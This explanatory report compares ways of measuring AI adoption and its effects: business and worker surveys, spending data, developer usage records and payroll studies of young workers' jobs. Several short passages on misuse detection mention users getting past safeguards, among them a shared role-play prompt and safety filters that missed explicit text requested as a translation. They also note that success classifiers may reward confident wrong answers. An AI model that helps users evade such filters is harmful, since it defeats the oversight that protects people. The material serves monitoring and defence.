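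Either firms underreport AI use or workers overreport it. The Census Bureau's own household survey found 55%, which suggests that firms underreport. If Pew's figure of 21% is right, there is no contradiction. The true rate is probably between the Census and executive figures, but nobody has asked a firm's managers and staff the same question and checked both answers against the firm's software accounts.

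The Census and worker surveys agree much better on which sectors use AI most than on the rates themselves. In late 2025, the information sector had the highest rate in both, at 37% of firms and 70% of workers. Finance and professional services followed, at 30–33% of firms and 62–63% of workers. Accommodation and food services had much lower rates, at 8% and 21%. But in wholesale trade, only 13% of firms reported using AI, compared with 48% of workers. Large wholesalers may account for some of this difference, but a supervisor looking for AI use that managers don't know about could reasonably start in a sector like this.

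### Why Europe seemed to be ahead

Surveys of workers show more AI use in the US than in Europe, but the main surveys of firms have shown the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this discrepancy to the wording of the questions. Three of its five authors, Bick, Blandin and Deming, run the Real-Time Population Survey.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the European survey, which covers firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. Respondents say whether their firm uses, for any business purpose, any of eight listed technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and language generation. Until November 2025, the US question covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

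The difference in wording had a large effect. Among European firms that used AI, 35% used it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and only about 21% in production. The European rate for any purpose was therefore about five times the rate for production alone. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US, so US firms were ahead of most of Europe on this narrower question, as US workers were.

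The St. Louis Fed economists then used the European pattern to estimate that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found a rate of only 17%. By then the rate for production had risen to 10%, from which the same method would have predicted 45%. So the wording explains why Europe seemed to be ahead, but the projection for the US was much too high.

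Leaving out the smallest firms hardly changes the US rate, so the economists suspect that it differs from Eurostat's because of how the question is asked. The Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, while Eurostat names eight technologies. The Bureau's two AI supplements, which had longer lists, also found higher rates. The explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by giving both questions to the same firms.

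As a separate check, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries the same question. The rate was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. This fits the surveys of workers, although the US lead may depend partly on weighting, because the US figure is 69% when all firms count equally.

According to Eurostat's latest figure, 19.95% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the 2024 rate as 13.5%. The 2025 rate ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of enterprises.

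These national figures are easier to compare with one another than with the US rate, because they come from the same questionnaire. The survey's main weakness for early warning is that it produces only one figure a year. The US rate rose by about seven points in the eleven months to October 2026, and a rise of that size in Europe could go unnoticed until the next annual release.

### Counting payments instead of answers

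Ramp, a financial technology company that manages business expenses, measures AI adoption without a questionnaire. Its AI Index is the share of its business customers that pay for AI products or services. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, gives a rate of 46.6% for December 2025, more than two and a half times the Census figure. Ramp's rate was above 50% by September 2026.

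In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian argues that the phrase "goods or services" in the old Census question confused respondents, and that the question missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. The Bureau's own interviews support both criticisms. Some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no and then described using AI to hire staff, manage projects or do the accounts. Kharazian supported the change in wording even though it broke the series.

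But the new wording raised the Census rate only to about 18%, so it does not explain why Ramp's figure is so much higher. The main reason is probably Ramp's customers, since a firm that chose a financial technology company to manage its expenses may also be quicker than most to buy other new software. Goldschlag considers the index uninformative about national trends unless Ramp reweights it to match the country's businesses.

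JPMorganChase's records suggest that adoption rates can depend heavily on which customers are counted. The bank's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* also counts payments for AI services, and treats a business as an adopter permanently after its first payment. Of the small businesses in its 2025 cohort, which took up AI faster than earlier cohorts, 10% had adopted it within six months. Ramp's index covers firms of all sizes and ages, so the comparison is loose, but the difference between the two adoption rates is very large.

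Ramp also has a commercial interest in the index, which brings it publicity, and Kharazian's article ends by promoting the company's report on business spending. That interest does not make the figures false, and Ramp acknowledges that it undercounts free use of Google's Gemini. But because the index serves Ramp's business, the company could stop publishing it whenever it ceased to be worthwhile, as Goldschlag warns, and a government that relied on it for monitoring would have no right to make Ramp continue.

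The index has nevertheless gained some official standing. FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, now carries 14 series from it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the latest result as "more than half of all businesses", although the series names refer to "Ramp Businesses". It also notes that the data omit free tools, AI features built into other software, and how heavily firms use the tools they pay for. These omissions lower Ramp's rate, while its customer base probably raises it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

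Payment records are especially useful for risk monitoring because they identify the supplier. In December 2025, 36.8% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google. By October 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. The Census survey cannot detect such a shift because it has no question about suppliers. If a serious fault appeared in one company's models, Ramp could estimate how many of its customers paid that company, but not which model they used or what they used it for.

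### Choosing a figure

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of firms that use AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The executives' survey provides an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. The table adds the European and spending data.

| Question | Source | Latest figure for 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of US firms use AI? | Census two-weekly survey | 18% | Probably misses much informal use |
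| What share of US workers use generative AI in their jobs? | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | Small sample, and sensitive to wording |
| What share of US workers are in firms with any AI? | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | Very broad list of technologies |
| How do EU countries compare? | Eurostat | 20% on average | One figure a year, and no firms with fewer than ten employees |
| Which AI companies do businesses pay? | Ramp AI Index | OpenAI 36.8%, Anthropic 16.7% | Covers only Ramp's customers |

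The choice of rate can change the apparent scale of a problem several times over. Suppose a regulator learns that popular chatbots have begun to give dangerous advice on handling industrial chemicals. Of every 100 US workers in late 2025, 78 were in firms with some form of AI, 41 used generative AI in their jobs and 12 used it daily. The 78 would be a poor estimate of the people at risk because it includes workers in firms whose only AI is a robot. The 41 who used generative AI are a better starting point, and the 12 daily users are a rough guide to how many might encounter the bad advice within a day. To find out how many of them handle chemicals, or ask a chatbot how to, the regulator would need records of what people type.

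## What AI developers' usage records show

Companies that run AI models already have records of what people type. These records show how people use AI as well as whether they do, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or on a questionnaire reaching the right employee. Because the conversations are private and too numerous for staff to read, several developers have had AI models read them and have published only the resulting statistics. The most detailed series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic started in early 2025 to track how people use its model, Claude.

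### From a conversation to a statistic

The index runs on a tool called Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the tool in *Clio*, and Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* how they adapted it to count work tasks. Suppose a nurse uses a personal Claude account to turn rough notes into a handover summary for the next shift. The conversation would become a statistic in five steps.

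1. Anthropic draws a random sample. For its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took one million conversations from a single week in November 2025, all from the Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
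3. Claude discards conversations unrelated to any occupation and matches the rest to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each job. The database lists 19,530 tasks, too many for Claude to consider at once, so Anthropic arranged them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude works its way down from a broad group to a single task, in this case perhaps recording patients' medical information.
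4. The software counts the conversations for each task and credits them to occupations. If three occupations share a task, each gets a third of the count.
5. The software deletes any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, so that no published figure describes a handful of people.

A fixed list of tasks cannot include uses that nobody foresaw, so Clio also forms groups from the conversations themselves. It converts each conversation's summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, puts summaries with similar numbers together, and has Claude write a title and description for each group. A final check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. In the January report, a group formed this way needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts.

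Handa and colleagues checked 150 of the task classifications by hand, using conversations that staff could read because users had submitted them as feedback. They judged 95% acceptable at the broadest level and 86% at the level of single tasks. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented chats on known topics, and it identified the right category 94% of the time. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations to run.

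Matching a conversation to a task does not identify the user's job. As Handa and colleagues point out, some nutrition questions come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals. The difference matters for risk because a dietitian is more likely to notice bad advice.

The minimum sizes also have a drawback, because they remove rare uses from the data. In a sample of a million conversations, they remove any task that accounts for fewer than 15 conversations (0.0015% of the total) and any bottom-up group below 0.05%. This protects users, but the most dangerous uses of AI are probably also rare, so the minimums would remove them too.

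### The five measures of January 2026

The index originally covered which tasks people brought to Claude and whether they were automating or augmenting their work. Automation here means handing Claude a task with little further input, and augmentation means working on it with Claude or learning from Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic added five measures, which Claude estimates from the conversation. The table gives the averages for Claude.ai, the consumer product, and for the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

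| Measure | What Claude estimates | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long the task takes a person without AI and with it, and whether the user has several tasks | 3.1 hours without AI, 15 minutes with it | 1.7 hours without AI, 5 minutes with it |
| Skill level | Years of schooling needed to understand the request and the reply, and whether the user could have managed without AI | 12.2 years for requests | – |
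| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal | 74% work |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | Lower |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |

Autonomy differs from automation in that it depends on how many decisions are left to the AI. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French has automated the task completely, but Claude has few decisions to make, compared with the hundreds involved in building a website.

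Autonomy and success bear most directly on risk. An AI system's mistake usually does harm only if nobody catches it in time. The success rate roughly indicates how often the system makes mistakes, and the autonomy score roughly indicates how much of its work goes unsupervised. If Claude omits an allergy from the handover summary, the nurse may notice when reading it. The nurse would not have that chance if an agent wrote the summary and filed it in the patient's record itself. The most worrying uses therefore combine high autonomy with low success. Outside researchers can look for these uses because Anthropic releases much of its data task by task.

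The success rate also counts conversations in which the AI helps a user do harm, such as by writing a flawless phishing email for a fraudster. A rise in the average could therefore mean that honest users are getting better help, that criminals are, or both.

The success rate is also a poor indicator of new capabilities, because users choose which tasks to bring. When a better model comes out, they may bring harder ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that the measured success rate might then not improve at all. In the API data, the rate falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the line would not reach 50% until about 19 hours, perhaps because users can correct Claude along the way. A sudden increase in the length of the tasks would probably be a better sign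 that people had found a new capability.

### What changed during 2026

Consumer use of Claude became more varied over the winter. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, compared a week in February with the November sample. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, which shows a weakness of measuring a single week.

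Among Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier, the share of successful conversations was about five percentage points higher than among newer users, or four points higher after controlling for task, model, country and other factors. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. If users are learning, the risk from a given model could change for some time after its release, as both careful and malicious users get better at using it.

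Two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of the API traffic in three months. One was sales, including drafting cold emails, and the other was trading, including monitoring markets and proposing investments. Either could still be a small part of the total, but a financial supervisor would want to know about the trading, and none of the business surveys in the earlier sections could have revealed it.

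Anthropic also uses the index to estimate how fast AI spreads between places. It divides a state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a state with average use scores 1. The January report then fitted a simple model in which the logarithm of each state's score shrinks by a factor β every three months:

ln(score now) = β × ln(score three months ago)

Anthropic estimated β, the share of a gap between states' usage scores that remains after each quarter, at 0.77 by the simplest method and at 0.89 by one that allows for random noise in the scores. If β is 1, the gaps never close. Ninety per cent of a gap closes after ln(0.1)/ln(β) quarters, which is about two years at 0.77 and five years at 0.89. Economically important technologies of the twentieth century took around fifty years. But Anthropic's estimate relied on the change over a single three-month period, and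 with three more months of data Anthropic raised it from 2–5 years to 5–9. When such records are used for early warning, the first estimate of a trend is likely to be badly off.

A change in the June report matters more for monitoring. Anthropic stopped relying on seven-day snapshots and began sampling conversations continuously, so it can now track use by the hour. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. The personal share of chats rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. A system that detects a rise in tax questions within a day could also detect a sudden wave of requests about a poison or a newly discovered software flaw, if someone had thought to look for it or the wave was large enough to form its own group.

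The June report also compared autonomy between products. On the five-point scale, sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat product and Cowork, another agent. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions using the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Regulators therefore need to know which product a firm uses as well as which model, because the product can greatly change how much supervision the model gets.

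In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Even careful employees will leave some output unread at that volume. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it may show where wider use of agents leads, and a rising ratio of agent hours to human hours would be a useful warning sign elsewhere.

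In mid-November, Anthropic's data page for the index still listed 26 June as its last update. The company had published narrower studies since then, including one of 207,049 sessions related to scientific research, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) summarises. A study of research use could help monitor dangerous science, but this one focused on how scientists spend their time.

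### ChatGPT and Copilot

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and a different mix of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The method resembled Anthropic's. An automated system classified a representative sample of conversations, 1.5 million of them according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of the researchers, who also helps run the Real-Time Population Survey, says the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.

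Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of ChatGPT messages to more than 70%, although work messages also increased in number. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming was a relatively small share, whereas computing and mathematical tasks account for about a third of conversations on Claude.ai. A government that had only Anthropic's index would think AI chatbots were largely tools for programmers, although most people who use one want help with daily life.

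The two sets of shares are not directly comparable. OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so a long conversation counts for more in OpenAI's figures. Anthropic also treats coursework as a separate category, while OpenAI mainly separates work from everything else.

Total volume matters as much as shares. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and treats this as evidence against the idea that people use ChatGPT mainly as a friend. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion is about 48 million messages a day. If even a tiny fraction of these came from people in crisis, the exposure to bad advice would be large. Anthropic's index is generally less useful here because a sample of one million gives shares, not totals. If a harmful use and all other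 use both doubled, the harmful use's share would stay the same.

*Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), a similar study by Microsoft, analysed 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot and recorded the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If a nurse asks how to reset an infusion pump, for example, the nurse's goal is to operate medical equipment and the AI's action is to give instruction. The distinction would help in judging risk, since a person stays in control if the AI explains how to set a pump but not if the AI sets it.

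Anthropic notes that it and Microsoft, working independently, both found that AI use for school is associated with lower national income, and personal or leisure use with higher income. Comparing results from companies with different customers and classifiers is probably the best check on such findings that outsiders can currently make.

### How far to trust the figures

The biggest weakness of these records is that each company's data covers only its own customers. In the survey that accompanied Anthropic's June report, about 30% of the 9,700 respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% of respondents were women. Weighting cannot make data on Claude's users representative of people who have never used it.

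Business use is harder to see than personal use, although it may carry more risk. The index's consumer sample leaves out the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy. The API sample covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it misses customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. If the triage tool from the first section ran on Claude in such a cloud, none of its recommendations would appear in the sample. No developer's records cover open-weight models that other people run on their own machines.

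Claude judges whether Claude succeeded using only the conversation, so it can't find out whether the code later crashed or whether the patient really was an emergency. A confident wrong answer that satisfies the user looks the same as a right one, so a new model that was more persuasive but no more accurate could raise the measured success rate. Anthropic compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts and claims only that they point in the right direction. That evidence is enough to support a broad comparison, but not to justify reporting a specific failure rate, such as 33%, to a supervisor.

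The API's lower rate needs particular caution because each API record is a single request and reply, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude often judges only a fragment, so some apparent failures may be unfinished work.

The time estimates have done better when tested. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two correlated.

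The classifier also changes. Between August and November 2025, the automated share of Claude.ai conversations fell by four points to 45%, and the augmented share rose by five to 52%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to collaborate more. But it had also replaced the classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. The company says such replacements tend to have modest effects, but a shift of four or five points is also modest, so the new classifier could explain it. The Census Bureau's change of wording created the same problem, but Anthropic, unlike the bureau, could solve it by running both models on the same conversations.

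Product changes can also distort the figures. Claude Code splits a job into many small API requests, and the index may label each one as a different task. As coding moved from chat to Claude Code, the statistics changed partly because the same work arrived as smaller requests.

The bottom-up groups are useful for discovering problems but not for measuring how common they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to assume the worst when describing conversations. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and it will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. To estimate how common a harm is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

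### Finding misuse in the same records

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, and when it does, it removes several of the privacy protections. There are no minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe one case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Staff found another network because its accounts all used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play.

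Usage records came closest to giving early warning of a new capability in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Its safety staff knew they could not foresee every danger, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used a computer. They then adjusted their safeguards and acted against some accounts. They did something similar before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

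Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to test Anthropic's automatic safety filters by comparing the two systems' results. They found that the filters often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. The filters also flagged harmless conversations, including some about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

The method works best on misuse that leaves a pattern across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can miss people who spread a harmful project across several companies' models. Catching a lone user who seeks help with a biological weapon would require other means, such as filters that check each conversation.

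OpenAI also searches its records for misuse and has regularly published reports on its findings since 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* described five campaigns whose accounts the company had banned, including two from Russia and one from Iran. The operators of one Russian campaign used OpenAI's models to debug a program that posted on Telegram and to write short political comments in Russian and English. The Iranian operators used the models to write and translate long articles, which they published on a website.

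These cases show how much a developer can learn by combining its records with information about what happened outside its chats. But everything the public knows about ChatGPT's part in these campaigns comes from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns OpenAI missed, how long the accounts were active before it noticed them, or whether it found cases it preferred not to publish.

### What outsiders get to see

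The published statistics leave out much of the information that matters most for risk. Before analysing use by country and state in the January report, Anthropic removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible violations. It also dropped the Seychelles and Wyoming entirely because much of the traffic from each that week was abusive, which the report mentions only in two footnotes. Both decisions make sense for a study of the economy, but for someone monitoring misuse, abuse extensive enough to distort a whole state's figures would be the main finding.

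*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the studies and gave the researchers only aggregate results. The Stanford group studied consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. More than half of the conversations involved someone delegating such work to Claude, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial matters. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept consequential tasks for themselves. The Stanford figure depends on how Claude interpreted the question, but it is closer to a measure of risk than most figures in the index.

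The researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. It also had the final say on which data to share. It altered or removed under 5% of the groups in each study, mostly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question's wording had produced misleading results. These reasons seem sound, but the researchers could not check them against the conversations.

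Privacy will limit how far such access can go. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's data. They failed, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more rare uses. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), other researchers study how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

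A regulator worried about chatbots' advice on industrial chemicals could get a good first answer from these records. Anthropic would need to write a question, run it on a million recent conversations for roughly $500, and report how many people had asked about handling chemicals and what Claude had told them. OpenAI and Google could do the same for their own users. Each company can refuse, or choose what to leave out of its answer, unless a law like those proposed in the US Congress requires it to respond.

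## Payroll records and the search for early job losses

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but not what happens to the people who used to do that work. Payroll records can show within weeks that employers have fewer people of a certain age in a certain occupation, though they don't include the reason. In August 2025, three economists at Stanford University used payroll records to report that employment of young workers was falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. Other economists have since disputed the cause.

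### Joining job titles to exposure scores

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, whose clients employ over 25 million workers. The sample includes only full-time workers under 70 with a known job title, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025. It covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22–25.

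The payroll records contain nothing about AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues added an occupational exposure score for each occupation, which estimates how much of the job's work AI could do. ADP's researchers had already matched more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupation codes. The scores came from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in the O*NET database and checked its ratings against human ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations into fifths by score. Software developers and customer service agents scored high, and nursing aides scored low.

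Their best-known result, a 16% relative fall in employment, compares workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with workers of the same age in the least exposed fifth. It comes from a model of this form:

ln(expected employment) = α(firm, fifth) + β(firm, month) + γ(fifth, month)

The α term is a firm's usual number of young workers in each fifth. The β term absorbs anything that affects all of a firm's young workers in a given month, such as a lost contract. The γ term is the remaining change in each fifth since October 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth. Suppose an insurer had 100 young programmers and 100 young maintenance workers in October 2022. If it now has 90 of each, γ is zero. If it now has 84 programmers and 100 maintenance workers, the number of programmers has fallen 16% relative to the number of maintenance workers. For older workers, the estimates were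 much smaller and not statistically significant.

This comparison largely rules out the possibility that exposed young people simply worked for struggling firms, but not a shock that hit exposed occupations in every firm, such as a correction after companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without computer occupations and without technology firms, and looked separately at jobs that people can and cannot do from home. The pattern remained, though it was much weaker among jobs held mostly by graduates.

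### A wider gap and a weaker estimate

The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) runs to June 2026 and has a new headline figure of 19%. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This calculation has no controls. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. The 16% figure measures something different and can't be compared with the 19%.

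The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank after the economists improved the matching of occupations to exposure scores and filled in many missing job codes. With the original rules for selecting firms, the estimate is now about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The table shows how much the result for 22–25-year-olds depends on the comparison.

| Comparison, late 2022 to June 2026 | Relative fall |
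|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three, no controls | 19% |
| Most against least exposed fifth, no controls | 18 points |
| The same, controlling for sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| The same, controlling for remote work | 15 points |
| The same, controlling for the share of graduates | 9 points |
| The same, with all three controls | 8 points (not significant) |
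| Most against least exposed fifth, within firms | 5% (not significant) |
| Second most against least exposed fifth, within firms | 12% |

The last two rows don't fit the AI explanation well, because the most exposed workers should have been affected most. With looser rules for selecting firms, both estimates are statistically significant, at about 7% and 11%, but their order doesn't change.

Controlling for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt the job market for graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, and they present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

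The revised paper also attributes the fall to reduced hiring of young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. There was no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of jobs still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

### Did the decline begin too early?

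In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the fall in young software and customer service jobs had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI did not let other companies build ChatGPT's technology into their software until March 2023, and it released a version for large firms that August. Employers across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their work around a chatbot so quickly.

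Job advertisements are consistent with the decline having started earlier. Iscenko and Curto Millet examined 238 million US postings and found that postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate increases in forty years. Junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in the result, but the dates of the postings are on record.

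They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it.

This arithmetic explains why employment would fall only among the young, but not why hiring fell further in exposed jobs than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than ageing would explain. They also find a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where people start work at more similar ages.

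Records of unemployment claims also suggest that job losses started early. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, estimated the monthly risk of claiming unemployment insurance in 22 broad occupational groups. In the groups more exposed to AI, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposed workers appear to do much worse after the release only when the model leaves out interest rates.

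Unemployment claims are a poor measure for new graduates, because those who have never been hired usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT was released, the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs highly exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs, so their difficulties were not limited to AI-exposed work.

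Brynjolfsson and colleagues have conceded part of this. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that with firm controls the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explained at least some of the earlier fall. The dispute is now mostly about what has happened since 2024.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation for that later period, because they stabilised and then fell while the gap kept widening. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that AI-exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others, because the most sensitive jobs include construction.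 That evidence is less solid, since it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020.

### Remote work as a rival cause

Remote work fits the later years better as an explanation. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms that keep it may go on preferring experienced staff. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

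Jobs that are more exposed to AI also tend to be easier to do remotely, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings across occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Taken alone, the two measures predict the decline in the junior share of new hires about equally well. By 2025, that share had fallen by around five percentage points in an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

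They also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors. This is a strength of the analysis because it considers whether employers offered remote work, not only whether their occupations would allow it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same model on the ADP records and got the opposite result. The effect of AI exposure grew when they added remote work, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. The two teams use different data and define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Because AI exposure and remote work are so closely correlated, such differences can change which one appears to matter. Lambert and Schindler's simulations suggest that errors in the AI scores would have to be implausibly large to produce their result, but the simulations cannot explain why the payroll data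 show the opposite.

Remote work and AI may also work together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), David Deming argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine tasks that machines could read. If so, the decline cannot be attributed entirely to one or the other.

The best government response depends on what caused the job losses. If Lambert and Schindler are right, better management of remote beginners would help, and they think firms can learn it. If AI is doing the work beginners used to do, better management will not bring the jobs back. Some measures, such as help for graduates looking for work, would be sensible either way and could begin before economists agree on the cause.

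### Why the household survey cannot settle it

The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, is the obvious place to look for early job losses because it produces the unemployment rate. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab used it to see whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, and Goldschlag reports that they found no significant change.

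That is good evidence against a general upheaval, and the ADP records are consistent with it. But evidence of this kind is a weak test for losses in entry-level jobs. If 8 of every 100 people in an occupation are aged 22–25 and their number falls by 19%, the occupation loses about 1.5% of its workers, or none if employers hire older workers in their place.

The survey reaches too few young workers in any one occupation to track their employment reliably. In recent years it has included between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22–25 each month. If the true number of young developers never changed and the survey found 36 on average, chance alone would often move the count to 30 or 42, about 17% either way. A real fall of 20% could easily be mistaken for noise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that monthly estimates for such groups commonly jump by 20% or more.

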